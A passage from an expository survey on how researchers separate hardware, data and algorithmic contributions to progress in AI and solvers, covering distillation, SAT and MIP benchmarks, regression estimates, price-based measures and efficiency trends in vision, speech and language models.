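Gundlach and colleagues define a training algorithm as everything except compute, which would include the data, as most estimates do. This can mislead people who take "algorithmic progress" to mean a series of clever inventions. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data should have its own term. He points out that Qwen3 is much stronger than Llama 2 and has almost the same design, but was trained on far more material resembling the tests. Llama 2 probably knows more about untested subjects, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. Millidge bases his argument on experience rather than measurements, and proposes an experiment that combines old and new methods with old and new data.

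Patel and Han ran a small version of that experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because loss isn't comparable across datasets of different difficulty, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Data improvements gave a 12.0-fold gain and model improvements a 3.7-fold gain. Measured in doublings, about two-thirds of the progress came from data.

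As in the ablations, the gains did not multiply. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57 times per year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years. The choice of benchmark also affected the ranking of the datasets. A varied collection of scientific papers, computer code and patents scored worse than an older collection of ordinary web pages, probably because the tests consisted of general questions in English, and a programming test might have reversed the order.

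A gain from filtering data can turn into a loss as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied five standard filters for removing poor text to a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample. Models trained on the unfiltered sample did worst when compute was low, but those with at least about 330 million parameters did best once compute was high enough. In the formula, f(C) for filtering starts above 1 and ends below it.

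One likely reason is that a large model has to train on a small filtered dataset many times over, while the unfiltered text still contains things it hasn't learned. The reversal therefore depends on the amount of text available as well as on compute. For the full 240-trillion-token crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that using no filter could become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP, up to 10,000 times the compute of today's largest training runs.

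### Distillation from a larger model

Waymo trains small "student" models to imitate larger "teacher" models, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If the small loss in performance doesn't matter, this looks like a 33-fold gain in training efficiency (1/0.03).

This calculation leaves out the teacher's training compute. If one teacher serves n students, the total compute per student is (0.03 + 1/n) times the teacher's. With one student the gain is 0.97, so distillation uses slightly more compute than training the teacher alone. The gain is 7.7 with ten students and 25 with a hundred.

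Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues tested this trade-off in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), using language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When a developer needs only one student and has to train a new teacher for it, ordinary training is the better use of compute. Distillation is better if the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to a level of student compute that rises with the student's size. With enough data or compute, ordinary training reaches a loss at least as low.

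Distillation therefore fits badly into effective compute. Ho notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't let a developer reach higher ones with 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying that developer's compute budget by 33 would overstate what its next model could do. For a self-driving car, though, a student model small enough to run on board is valuable even if distillation saved no training compute overall.

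### Capabilities the old method can't reach

The definition fails when an old method's error levels off at E₁ and a new method's error can go lower. Let C* be the compute at which the new method reaches E₁. However much compute the old method gets, the new one can match it with less than C*, so f(C) rises without limit. In the other direction, no amount of compute lets the old method match a new model trained with more than C*, so C′/C doesn't exist.

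Toolformer, one of the systems that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3 on questions about dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues recorded a gain of more than 20. That lower bound means very little for a question such as what day it is today, because text collected last year doesn't contain the answer and a larger training run on the same text won't add it.

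An old method may also be unable to use the compute at all. Patel and Han argue that much model research was valuable mainly because it made large training runs possible, by preventing numerical breakdowns and memory shortages. If a 2019 recipe fails partway through a run of 10^25 FLOP, it produces no result at that scale for a newer recipe to match. Patel and Han's measured gain of 3.7 for model improvements comes from runs small enough for the old recipe to finish, so it leaves out the value of making larger runs possible.

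## Methods for separating hardware from algorithms

A compute-equivalent gain compares two methods. Explaining a whole field's progress also requires knowing how much computing power grew over the same years and how much that growth improved results. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms in five ways. Running old programs on new machines isolates the effect of better processors. Counting training operations can't do this, because the count also rises when a developer buys more chips.

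### Old programs on new machines

The most direct test is to run an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine, using the same problems in all four combinations. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this for the satisfiability problem (SAT) in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver takes a logical formula, such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)", and looks for true or false values for the variables that make the whole formula true.

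The experiment used a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019, with three solvers from each era. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (1996–2003) | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers (2016–2019) | 46.8% | 95.5% |

The new machine alone added 13.7 percentage points and the new solvers alone added 20.5, so algorithms contributed more. But if we count every problem that at least one of a team's three solvers finished, the old solvers on the new machine and the new solvers on the old machine tie at 124 problems.

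The result also depends on which programs are tested. Moving to the new machine increased the number of problems solved by one old solver, siege, from 37 to 93, but by another, Grasp, only from 73 to 76. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 solver contest, solved only 77 on the old machine, the fewest of the three new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its tuning for modern hardware partly explains this. If so, some of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from a better fit between program and machine.

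Running times show how much faster solvers became, which counts of solved problems don't. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured running times for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints, and for mixed-integer programming, where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. To measure hardware progress, they ran the same old code on a Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor, which was about 20 times faster. To measure algorithmic progress, they ran old and new solvers on the modern processor. The new solvers were about 9 times faster at linear problems and about 50 times faster at mixed-integer ones.

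Multiplying the factors gives total speed-ups of 180 and 1,000. Koch and colleagues couldn't test every combination of old and new solvers and machines, because no current solver runs on the old 32-bit computers. They timed a few mixed-integer problems with old solvers on the old machine and new solvers on the new one, and the speed-ups ranged from 33-fold to 43,725-fold.

The factor of 50 covers only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. On a newer set of 240 problems, the old solvers failed to finish 149 even on the modern machine, while the new ones typically needed under two minutes. Including these failures in the average requires assigning a running time to a program that never finished. If that running time is set to the time limit, the average speed-up is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit, for the same programs on the same machine.

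This sensitivity makes the older, much larger estimates hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, report that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years on fixed hardware. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speed-up between 1991 and 2015. Koch and colleagues' factor of 50 over two decades works out to one doubling every three and a half years. The periods only partly overlap, so progress may have slowed, but the choice of problems and time limits probably explains some of the difference.

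Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked for a pattern in algorithmic progress across SAT, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms supplied between a third and a half of the combined gains. Grace mostly worked from existing records, often estimating the hardware contribution and subtracting it from total progress.

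Chess suits this subtraction fairly well, because each doubling of a program's speed adds a roughly constant number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades. A player rated 50 points above an opponent can expect to score about 57%. Estimates of hardware's effect are noisy, but they are consistent with hardware supplying about half of that gain. The split was similar for Go programs, although each doubling of speed added less than the one before.

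Grace warns that fields often attract attention because they have improved quickly. In SAT contests, whose organisers set the rules in advance, solvers improved by only 5 to 15% a year, while surveys using problems chosen afterwards showed much faster progress. Most of the six fields also involve no training, so their results may not carry over to neural networks.

### Retraining to one fixed score

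For neural networks, researchers can choose a fixed score, train models from successive years until each reaches it, and count the operations each needs. Chip speed does not affect this count. Using this method, Hernandez and Brown found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold.

The oldest method must be able to reach the chosen score, so the score is usually low by current standards, and the test underestimates any newer method whose advantage grows with compute. The test can also overestimate progress, because researchers who spend years on one benchmark may find tricks that help little elsewhere. Counting operations also ignores the time each method spends waiting for memory.

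Retraining old models takes work, so some researchers instead look up which published models reached a given score and fit a line to their training compute over time. Epoch AI notes that these lines are often fitted to only a handful of models, and that noise can produce estimates as implausible as a 30,000-fold improvement per year.

### Regression on many published models

A regression can use models that reached different scores with different amounts of compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a scaling law for a model's loss and added a term for time. In simplified notation, their formula is

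L = E + A / (N^a · e^(a′t)) + B / (D^b · e^(b′t))

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove. N is the number of parameters, and A/N^a is the error from limited model size. D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^b is the error from limited data. The exponents a and b determine how much a bigger model and a bigger dataset reduce these errors. Time t is the number of years since a reference date, and a′ and b′ are the rates at which better methods shrink each error when N and D stay the same.

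A model with N parameters trained t years after the reference date does as well as an older one with N · e^((a′/a)t) parameters. The same holds for data with b′/b. Since training compute is about 6ND, the efficiency of compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and its doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 / (a′/a + b′/b)

Suppose a and b are both 0.1, a′ is 0.03 and b′ is 0.05. Parameter efficiency then grows at a rate of 0.3 a year and data efficiency at 0.5. These rates sum to 0.8, so better methods multiply effective compute by e^0.8, or about 2.2, each year, doubling it every 10.4 months. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to about 230 language models and found a doubling time of roughly 8 months.

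The formula assumes that methods improve steadily and that the exponents never change. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions, and those with different or changing exponents predicted held-out results almost as well as the one they chose. The data therefore can't establish with much confidence whether new methods reduced the compute needed by the same factor at every scale or by more in larger runs. Time and compute also rise together. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the training compute of notable models, so a regression can easily attribute to time an improvement that appeared only because training runs grew. Their experiments traced most of the gain in language models to two scale-dependent changes.

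Cunningham and colleagues compare this way of measuring algorithmic progress to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital. Anything the formula leaves out or gets wrong ends up in the remainder.

Researchers have used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, to turn a fitted formula into shares of credit. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. In the SAT results, for example, the new machine adds 13.7 points if it comes first and 48.7 if it comes after the new solvers. The average is 31.2, or 45% of the total gain of 69.2 points, and the solvers get the other 55%. But the machine's share is 20% in one order and 70% in the other. Erdil and Besiroglu applied the rule to image recognition and, as Ho and colleagues report, attributed between 25 and 70% of the progress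 to algorithms.

### When better laboratories also train bigger models

Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that all laboratories have equally good methods on a given date. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and they may also choose different amounts of compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can make the estimate of algorithmic progress too high or too low.

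If the laboratories with the largest datasets also have the best methods, their models have low loss for both reasons, but a regression that doesn't account for the difference in methods attributes the whole advantage to dataset size. The fitted b is then too high, so b′/b, the rate of algorithmic progress, is too low. The opposite bias can occur if a laboratory with better methods stops training early because its model already beats its rivals. Models trained on less data then have unexpectedly low loss, which makes b too low and the estimated rate of progress too high.

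Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The regression gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on Whitfill's assumption about how much laboratories differ, so the results illustrate the bias and are not corrections to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

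The real data may contain a larger error. Experiments that keep the method fixed put b at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression puts it at about 0.04. If selection bias caused the whole difference, the regression would overstate progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. Ho has since conceded in an Epoch AI essay that the objection is potentially devastating, but still thinks progress of several times a year is likely because different approaches support it. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they share the same bias, and Whitfill argues that selection bias affects almost any estimate based on models whose developers chose how much compute to use.

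One partial remedy is to measure the benefit of compute only within families of models built to the same recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this in its main analysis but finds only three families with enough data. Using all models gives a larger sample but overstates the benefit of compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Two variants of the estimate put algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold and 2.7-fold a year, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.6 to 4.8 and 1.1 to 6.5, respectively.

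### Changing one component at a time

Controlled experiments, such as swapping components in language models, avoid selection bias because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. They also show which inventions mattered, while a regression gives only their combined effect.

The main difficulty is that components affect one another, which is why the separate gains in language models didn't multiply to the measured total. Koch and colleagues describe two errors this causes when testing mixed-integer solvers. A feature may look weak when tested alone, because one step that simplifies a problem can let another simplify it further. When a developer switches a feature off, the remaining ones often partly make up for its loss, which hides some of its value.

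Commercial developers also don't publish all of their methods, so outside researchers can test only the inventions they know about.

### Deflating the price of a fixed capability

Prices are public even when a developer keeps its training compute secret. A researcher can track the lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score and divide the fall in that price by the improvement in hardware performance per dollar. The result is an estimate of the gain from algorithms.

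Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe this as six times faster than the fall in the price of compute. The ratio holds when both changes are counted in doublings, since a 13-fold change is 3.7 doublings and the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips is 0.58. Dividing 13 by 1.49 to remove the improvement in chips leaves an 8.7-fold yearly fall in price, which would include any cuts in the sellers' profit margins.

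In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the effect of profit margins by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. For each model, the researchers multiplied the number of tokens used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token they could find. They then estimated how much the cost of achieving a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025.

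On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science, the price for the best-value open models fell 4.60-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for hardware and attributed 3.22-fold a year to algorithms, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. They made a small error by multiplying by 0.7, as if hardware costs fell by 30% a year. Their source reports that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, so they should have divided by 1.3, which gives 3.54. Dividing by Epoch AI's more recent figure of 1.49 gives 3.09. Both results are well inside the interval.

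The choice of models matters far more. Including every open model, rather than only those that beat earlier ones on score or price, gives an estimate of 0.85 for the same exam, which would mean that algorithms got slightly worse. Using the best-value models, both open and closed, gives 8.17 on a mathematics benchmark. The fall in price also depends on the score. Before the hardware adjustment, the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

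Operations per dollar also leaves out memory bandwidth and the links between chips. If those improved faster per dollar than arithmetic did, the calculation counts some hardware progress as algorithmic progress.

The price method measures the cost of running a model, while retraining and regression measure the compute needed to train one. A developer can make a small model cheap to run by training it for much longer than usual, which lowers its price but raises its training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needs the running cost and so relies mainly on the 3.22 figure. Because that figure comes from a few open models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three training-based estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year.

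### Why a percentage split can fail

Even perfect measurements may not give a single percentage for hardware's share of progress, because hardware and algorithms can multiply each other's effects.

The share of a speed-up credited to hardware can depend on whether hardware or algorithms are counted first. Koch and colleagues measured average speed-ups on mixed-integer problems of 20 times from computers and 50 times from solvers. With both gains, a problem that needed 1,000 seconds in 2001 would take 1 second. If the computer is counted first, it cuts the time to 50 seconds, which is 950 of the 999 seconds saved, or 95%. If the solver is counted first, it cuts the time to 20 seconds, and the computer saves only 19 more, or 2%.

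Counting doublings removes this dependence on order. The computer supplied 4.3 of the 10 doublings, or 43%, regardless of which upgrade is counted first. By the same calculation, hardware supplied 58% of the doublings in linear programming. This method works when each input multiplies speed by a fixed factor regardless of the other, but the SAT experiment suggests that the results people care about often don't follow that pattern. The old solvers on the old machine solved 87 problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one solver finished it. Upgrading the machine alone added 37, as did upgrading the solvers alone. Upgrading both added 111, so a third of the gain required both upgrades. The Shapley value divides that third equally between hardware and algorithms, but nothing in the experiment shows that an equal division is right.

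Sometimes hardware or an algorithm is nearly useless without the other. In 2008 researchers published a linear programming problem with 29 million variables. The simplex algorithm, the classic method for such problems, wasn't suitable, and the alternative, a barrier method, needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had. The first person to solve the problem had to keep data outside main memory, and the run took 139 days. With modern software and plenty of memory, it takes 16.5 hours. That improvement depended on the software and the memory together, so it can't be divided into a percentage for each.

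Hardware and algorithmic improvements can also interfere with each other. Newer processors gain much of their speed by doing more work in parallel, and a mixed-integer solver's search used to have many separate branches that could be processed this way. Better algorithms now remove many of those branches, leaving less work for the extra processor cores.

It is more useful to ask what would happen if either hardware or algorithms stopped improving. On the SAT problems, the old solvers reached 40.0% on the 2019 machine, while the new solvers reached 46.8% on the 1999 machine. Both figures are measurements, so they require no rule for dividing credit between hardware and algorithms. They are also relevant to engineers' decisions, since a company whose robot can't carry a more powerful computer needs to know what better algorithms can do on the computer it already has.

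## Measured progress in perception

Most of what researchers know about the rate of progress in perception comes from one task, naming the main object in a photograph. The standard test is ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled training images in a thousand categories. AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest greatly increased interest in neural networks, so later studies use AlexNet as their baseline.

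### Matching AlexNet with less compute

For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 image classifiers, including AlexNet, mostly with public code. The developers of a sixteenth, EfficientNet, supplied its figures. The target was AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, the share of test images for which the correct label was among the network's five highest-ranked labels. The table shows the networks that set a new record for the least training compute needed to reach this target, with dates from a list that OpenAI published.

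| Network | Year | Passes through the training images | Training compute (10^15 FLOP) | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 266 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 61 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 13 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 11 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 6 | 44 |

The 44-fold reduction in compute means that efficiency doubled about every 16 months. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as many operations per image. Some newer networks needed more compute than AlexNet to reach this target. VGG-11 needed 38% more, although its final accuracy was higher.

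Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, gives an 11-fold hardware gain over the same seven years. Training cost is the number of operations times the price of each, so the two gains multiply to cut it 484-fold. Hernandez and Brown also applied this reasoning to the largest training runs, whose compute grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Multiplying by the 25-fold algorithmic gain up to 2018 gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. That estimate assumes that savings measured on a small image classifier also apply to huge systems for games and language, an assumption they acknowledge is speculative.

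The figure of 44 is also uncertain. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the training schedule of every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured saving by a factor of 2 to 4. But their method leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier systems, so they think 44 may be far too low as a measure of all progress in the period.

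For a higher target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of the ResNet-50 network, they report a 10-fold reduction in compute and an efficiency doubling time of 17 months. But OpenAI's list gives compute figures of 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days for the two networks compared, which imply a 23-fold reduction and therefore a shorter doubling time. For translation between English and French, they used the same method and found a 61-fold reduction in three years, or a doubling of efficiency every six months.

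### Running a classifier on a fixed computer

On board a car or robot, the number of operations needed per image matters more than training compute. According to Hernandez and Brown, ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy five years later with 18 times fewer operations per image, which means efficiency doubled every 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 after three and a half years with 10 times fewer operations, a doubling every 13 months. Each rate comes from a single pair of networks.

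*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) compared networks that use about as many operations per image as AlexNet, roughly 1.4 billion. The networks' top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, rose from 56.5% in 2012 to 79.1% in 2019. The most accurate network of 2021 scored 90.2% but used more than 700 times as many operations.

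More recent energy measurements are less encouraging for small computers. *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024) found that newer classifiers consistently raised accuracy at the high-energy end, but that energy savings at lower accuracy were "somewhat inconsistent". A designer with a fixed battery therefore can't count on the halving times of 13 to 15 months continuing.

### A formula fitted to 124 networks

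Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used regression instead of retraining, with a dataset of 124 networks tested on ImageNet. Their formula for top-1 accuracy is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. With their fitted values,

C = 0.889 + 0.159t + 0.154 ln(c)

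D = 1.783 + 0.019t + 0.063 ln(d)

Here t is years since 2012, and c and d are the training compute and the number of training images, both as multiples of AlexNet's. For AlexNet itself, σ(C) is 0.71 and σ(D) is 0.86, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 61%. With the same compute and images but 2019 methods, it predicts 77%.

Each year of better methods adds 0.159 to C, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many resampled versions of the data and estimated that effective compute doubles about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That interval corresponds to methods improving between 1.4-fold and 8-fold a year, and the lower rate is no faster than that of chips.

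The 16-month estimate from retraining lies inside the interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other. They also cover different networks, because Erdil and Besiroglu excluded those designed by automated search, including EfficientNet, the endpoint of the 44-fold saving. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) found that three years of better methods were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, or a doubling every 11 months. This only weakly confirms Erdil and Besiroglu's result, because they built their dataset by extending the one from this earlier study.

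Epoch AI's summary attributes roughly 45% of progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. The compute share includes higher spending as well as better chips. The shares depend on which networks are compared. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65% and compute for the rest. Between two later networks, ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, algorithms account for 25%, compute for 50% and data for 25%. The algorithms' share fell because developers increased compute and data so much, and it isn't evidence that algorithmic progress slowed down, since the formula assumes a constant rate.

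Erdil and Besiroglu also separated methods that save compute from methods that save data. Converted to yearly factors, their rates are about 2.7 for effective compute and 1.5 for effective data, and the interval for data includes no improvement. Methods that save compute account for more than three-quarters of the algorithmic progress. Anyone short of images rather than processors would have gained much less from this decade of research than the nine-month figure suggests.

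### How the accuracy target changes the rate

In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how quickly the compute needed for a fixed accuracy falls at different targets.

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

The rate for the highest target is more than ten times the rate for the lowest. Halving every 0.67 months would mean a 250,000-fold fall in a year, which is implausible as a general rate of research progress.

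The jump comes from a ceiling on accuracy in the fitted formula. However much compute a developer uses, σ(C) can't exceed 1, so accuracy can't exceed σ(D). For a network trained on ImageNet's own images, that ceiling is 85.6% with 2012 methods and 85.8% with methods from a year later. The difference hardly matters at a target of 70%, where the required compute falls 3.1-fold in the year. At a target of 85%, the old methods need a vast amount of compute because the target is only 0.6 points below their ceiling. Raising the ceiling slightly removes most of that need, and the required compute falls 23-fold.

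The tenfold range therefore depends on the yearly gain in the use of data, which is 0.019 in the formula for D. Its 95% interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089, so the gain could be zero. If it were, the formula would give about 8 months at every target. The general warning still holds, since an old method may never reach a modern score. But Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that the low AlexNet target helps explain why retraining gave a slower rate than theirs. Their table gives 7.7 months at a similarly low target, so most of the gap between 9 and 16 months must have another cause.

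### Speech

Speech has scaling laws but no comparable history of yearly progress. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers on up to 23,000 hours of spoken commands to predict the next few hundredths of a second of sound. The part of the loss that training can remove fell as compute to the power of −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for Transformers, so halving it took 63.5 times the compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times with a Transformer. The loss approached the same minimum for both, which suggests that the remaining loss comes from the recordings rather than the network's design.

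LSTMs did better at small sizes, so the Transformer's advantage depends on scale, as it does in text. The two slopes give an exponent of 0.15 in the formula for compute-equivalent gain, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.4, compared with nearly 2 in Gundlach and colleagues' language experiments. However, Droppo and Elibol measured how well the networks predicted sound and left the effect on transcription errors to later research.

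A training method that helps with images may do little for speech. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which entrants could change only the training algorithm, while the hardware, networks and data stayed the same. Compared with a standard method, the winning entry cut training time by 53% for an image Transformer on ImageNet, but by only 13% and 5% for two speech recognisers.

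### Estimates since 2022

Since 2022, no one appears to have estimated the yearly rate of algorithmic progress in object detection (finding each object and drawing a box around it), segmentation (marking which pixels belong to each object), depth estimation or speech recognition. The same may be true of video. In October 2026, Tadepalli still used the nine-month figure from 2022 for computer vision. Newer speech research, such as *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), relates performance to compute but doesn't track it over time.

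Older evidence on detection suggests that image classification may not be typical. Thompson and colleagues estimated training compute from the number, speed and running time of the processors. Cutting the error by a tenth was associated with about 4 times as much compute in classification and roughly 190 times as much in detection. They also tried to include speech recognition, but too few papers reported their compute.

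The clearest newer record is for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten categories. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) compares methods for reaching 94% accuracy, with their times converted to the same Nvidia A100 chip. The best time fell from 10.4 seconds in 2019 to 6.3 in 2023 and 3.29 in 2024, or by half about every three years. Part of the last gain came from software that uses the chip more fully rather than from a better algorithm. This rate is slower than either ImageNet estimate, but it comes from a small contest among people who were already competing for speed. The gain over a longer period is much larger. The best system of 2011 scored only 80.5% and used 26 times as many operations as Jordan's method.

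### Perception inside general models

ImageNet has little room left for this kind of measurement, because the best accuracy had passed 90% by 2021 and estimated rates become unstable as accuracy approaches its maximum. Many of the best networks had also trained on images outside ImageNet, so two networks with the same score may have learned from very different amounts of data.

Developers have also changed how they train machines to see. CLIP, an early example, learns by matching a large collection of images to their captions. It can then classify an ImageNet photograph by choosing the category name that fits best, without training on ImageNet's labels. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023) describes a model that classified 83.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly this way and trained about 33 times faster than a comparable open version of CLIP. The paper also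 reports that larger networks can learn from fewer pieces of each image and caption. Researchers can still count the compute in this case, because the whole training run is matching images to text.

A general vision-language model uses the same parameters to learn from images, text and code, and what it learns from text can help it recognise objects in images. Suppose a training run uses 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of it on images. Counting only that tenth as perception compute ignores what the model learned about objects from text, while counting the whole run includes compute used for learning to program. The two counts differ by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. At one doubling every nine months, that difference equals two and a half years of progress.

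Speech is moving in the same direction, as developers build recognisers like those in *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) around language models. Researchers could still track the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of seeing or hearing without dividing up the training compute. But if the price fell, they couldn't tell whether the model had become more efficient at perception or at everything else it does to produce an answer.

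## Measured progress in reasoning

Most measurements of progress in reasoning begin with text prediction, because researchers have recorded it for longer than any test of mathematics or programming. Ho and colleagues fitted their regression to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard text collection. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. Extending this trend over the nine years from 2014 gave a saving of about 22,000-fold, but no comparison within their data showed a saving of even 10,000-fold.

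Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, or 20 doublings. The 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms equals 14.4 doublings, so compute accounted for 58% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also applied the Shapley value to pairs of models and credited larger models and datasets with 60 to 95% of the improvement. They credited better methods with 44% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. They found no clear slowdown in research over that time, but developers had begun to use far more compute.

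### How precise the eight months are

The estimate appeared first as a preprint and later in a conference version, with different margins of error.

| Version | What the interval covers | Halving time | Interval | Interval as a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | One preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Conference | One preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) | 2.1 to 12 |
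| Conference | Many formulas pooled | 7.5 months | 2 to 22 months (90%) | 1.5 to 64 |

Ho and colleagues' conference abstract gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, while the preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. With the same data and method, the 90% interval would be narrower. It is much wider here because it includes uncertainty about the formula as well as noise in the data.

The fast end of the wide interval is hard to believe, and Ho and colleagues are sceptical of it too. The slow end, a halving every 22 months, is more plausible. It equals a gain of about 1.5 times a year, the same rate at which chips improve in operations per dollar, and over nine years it would give a 30-fold saving instead of a 22,000-fold one. Methods for predicting text probably improved faster than chips, but the data don't exclude equal rates. The range of 2 to 6 times a year in the *International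 AI Safety Report 2026* matches the preprint's narrower interval.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Newer estimates use test scores instead of loss. Each test covers only a few years, since early models fail nearly every question and later ones get nearly every question right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, describes a way to join many tests into one scale. It uses the formula

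score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the researchers could place 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. The tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

They then separated compute from methods with

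C = k ln(F) + b

where F is training compute and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Three families of Llama models, each built to one recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives 5.9, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year. The range is 1 to 50, mainly because k is so uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20.

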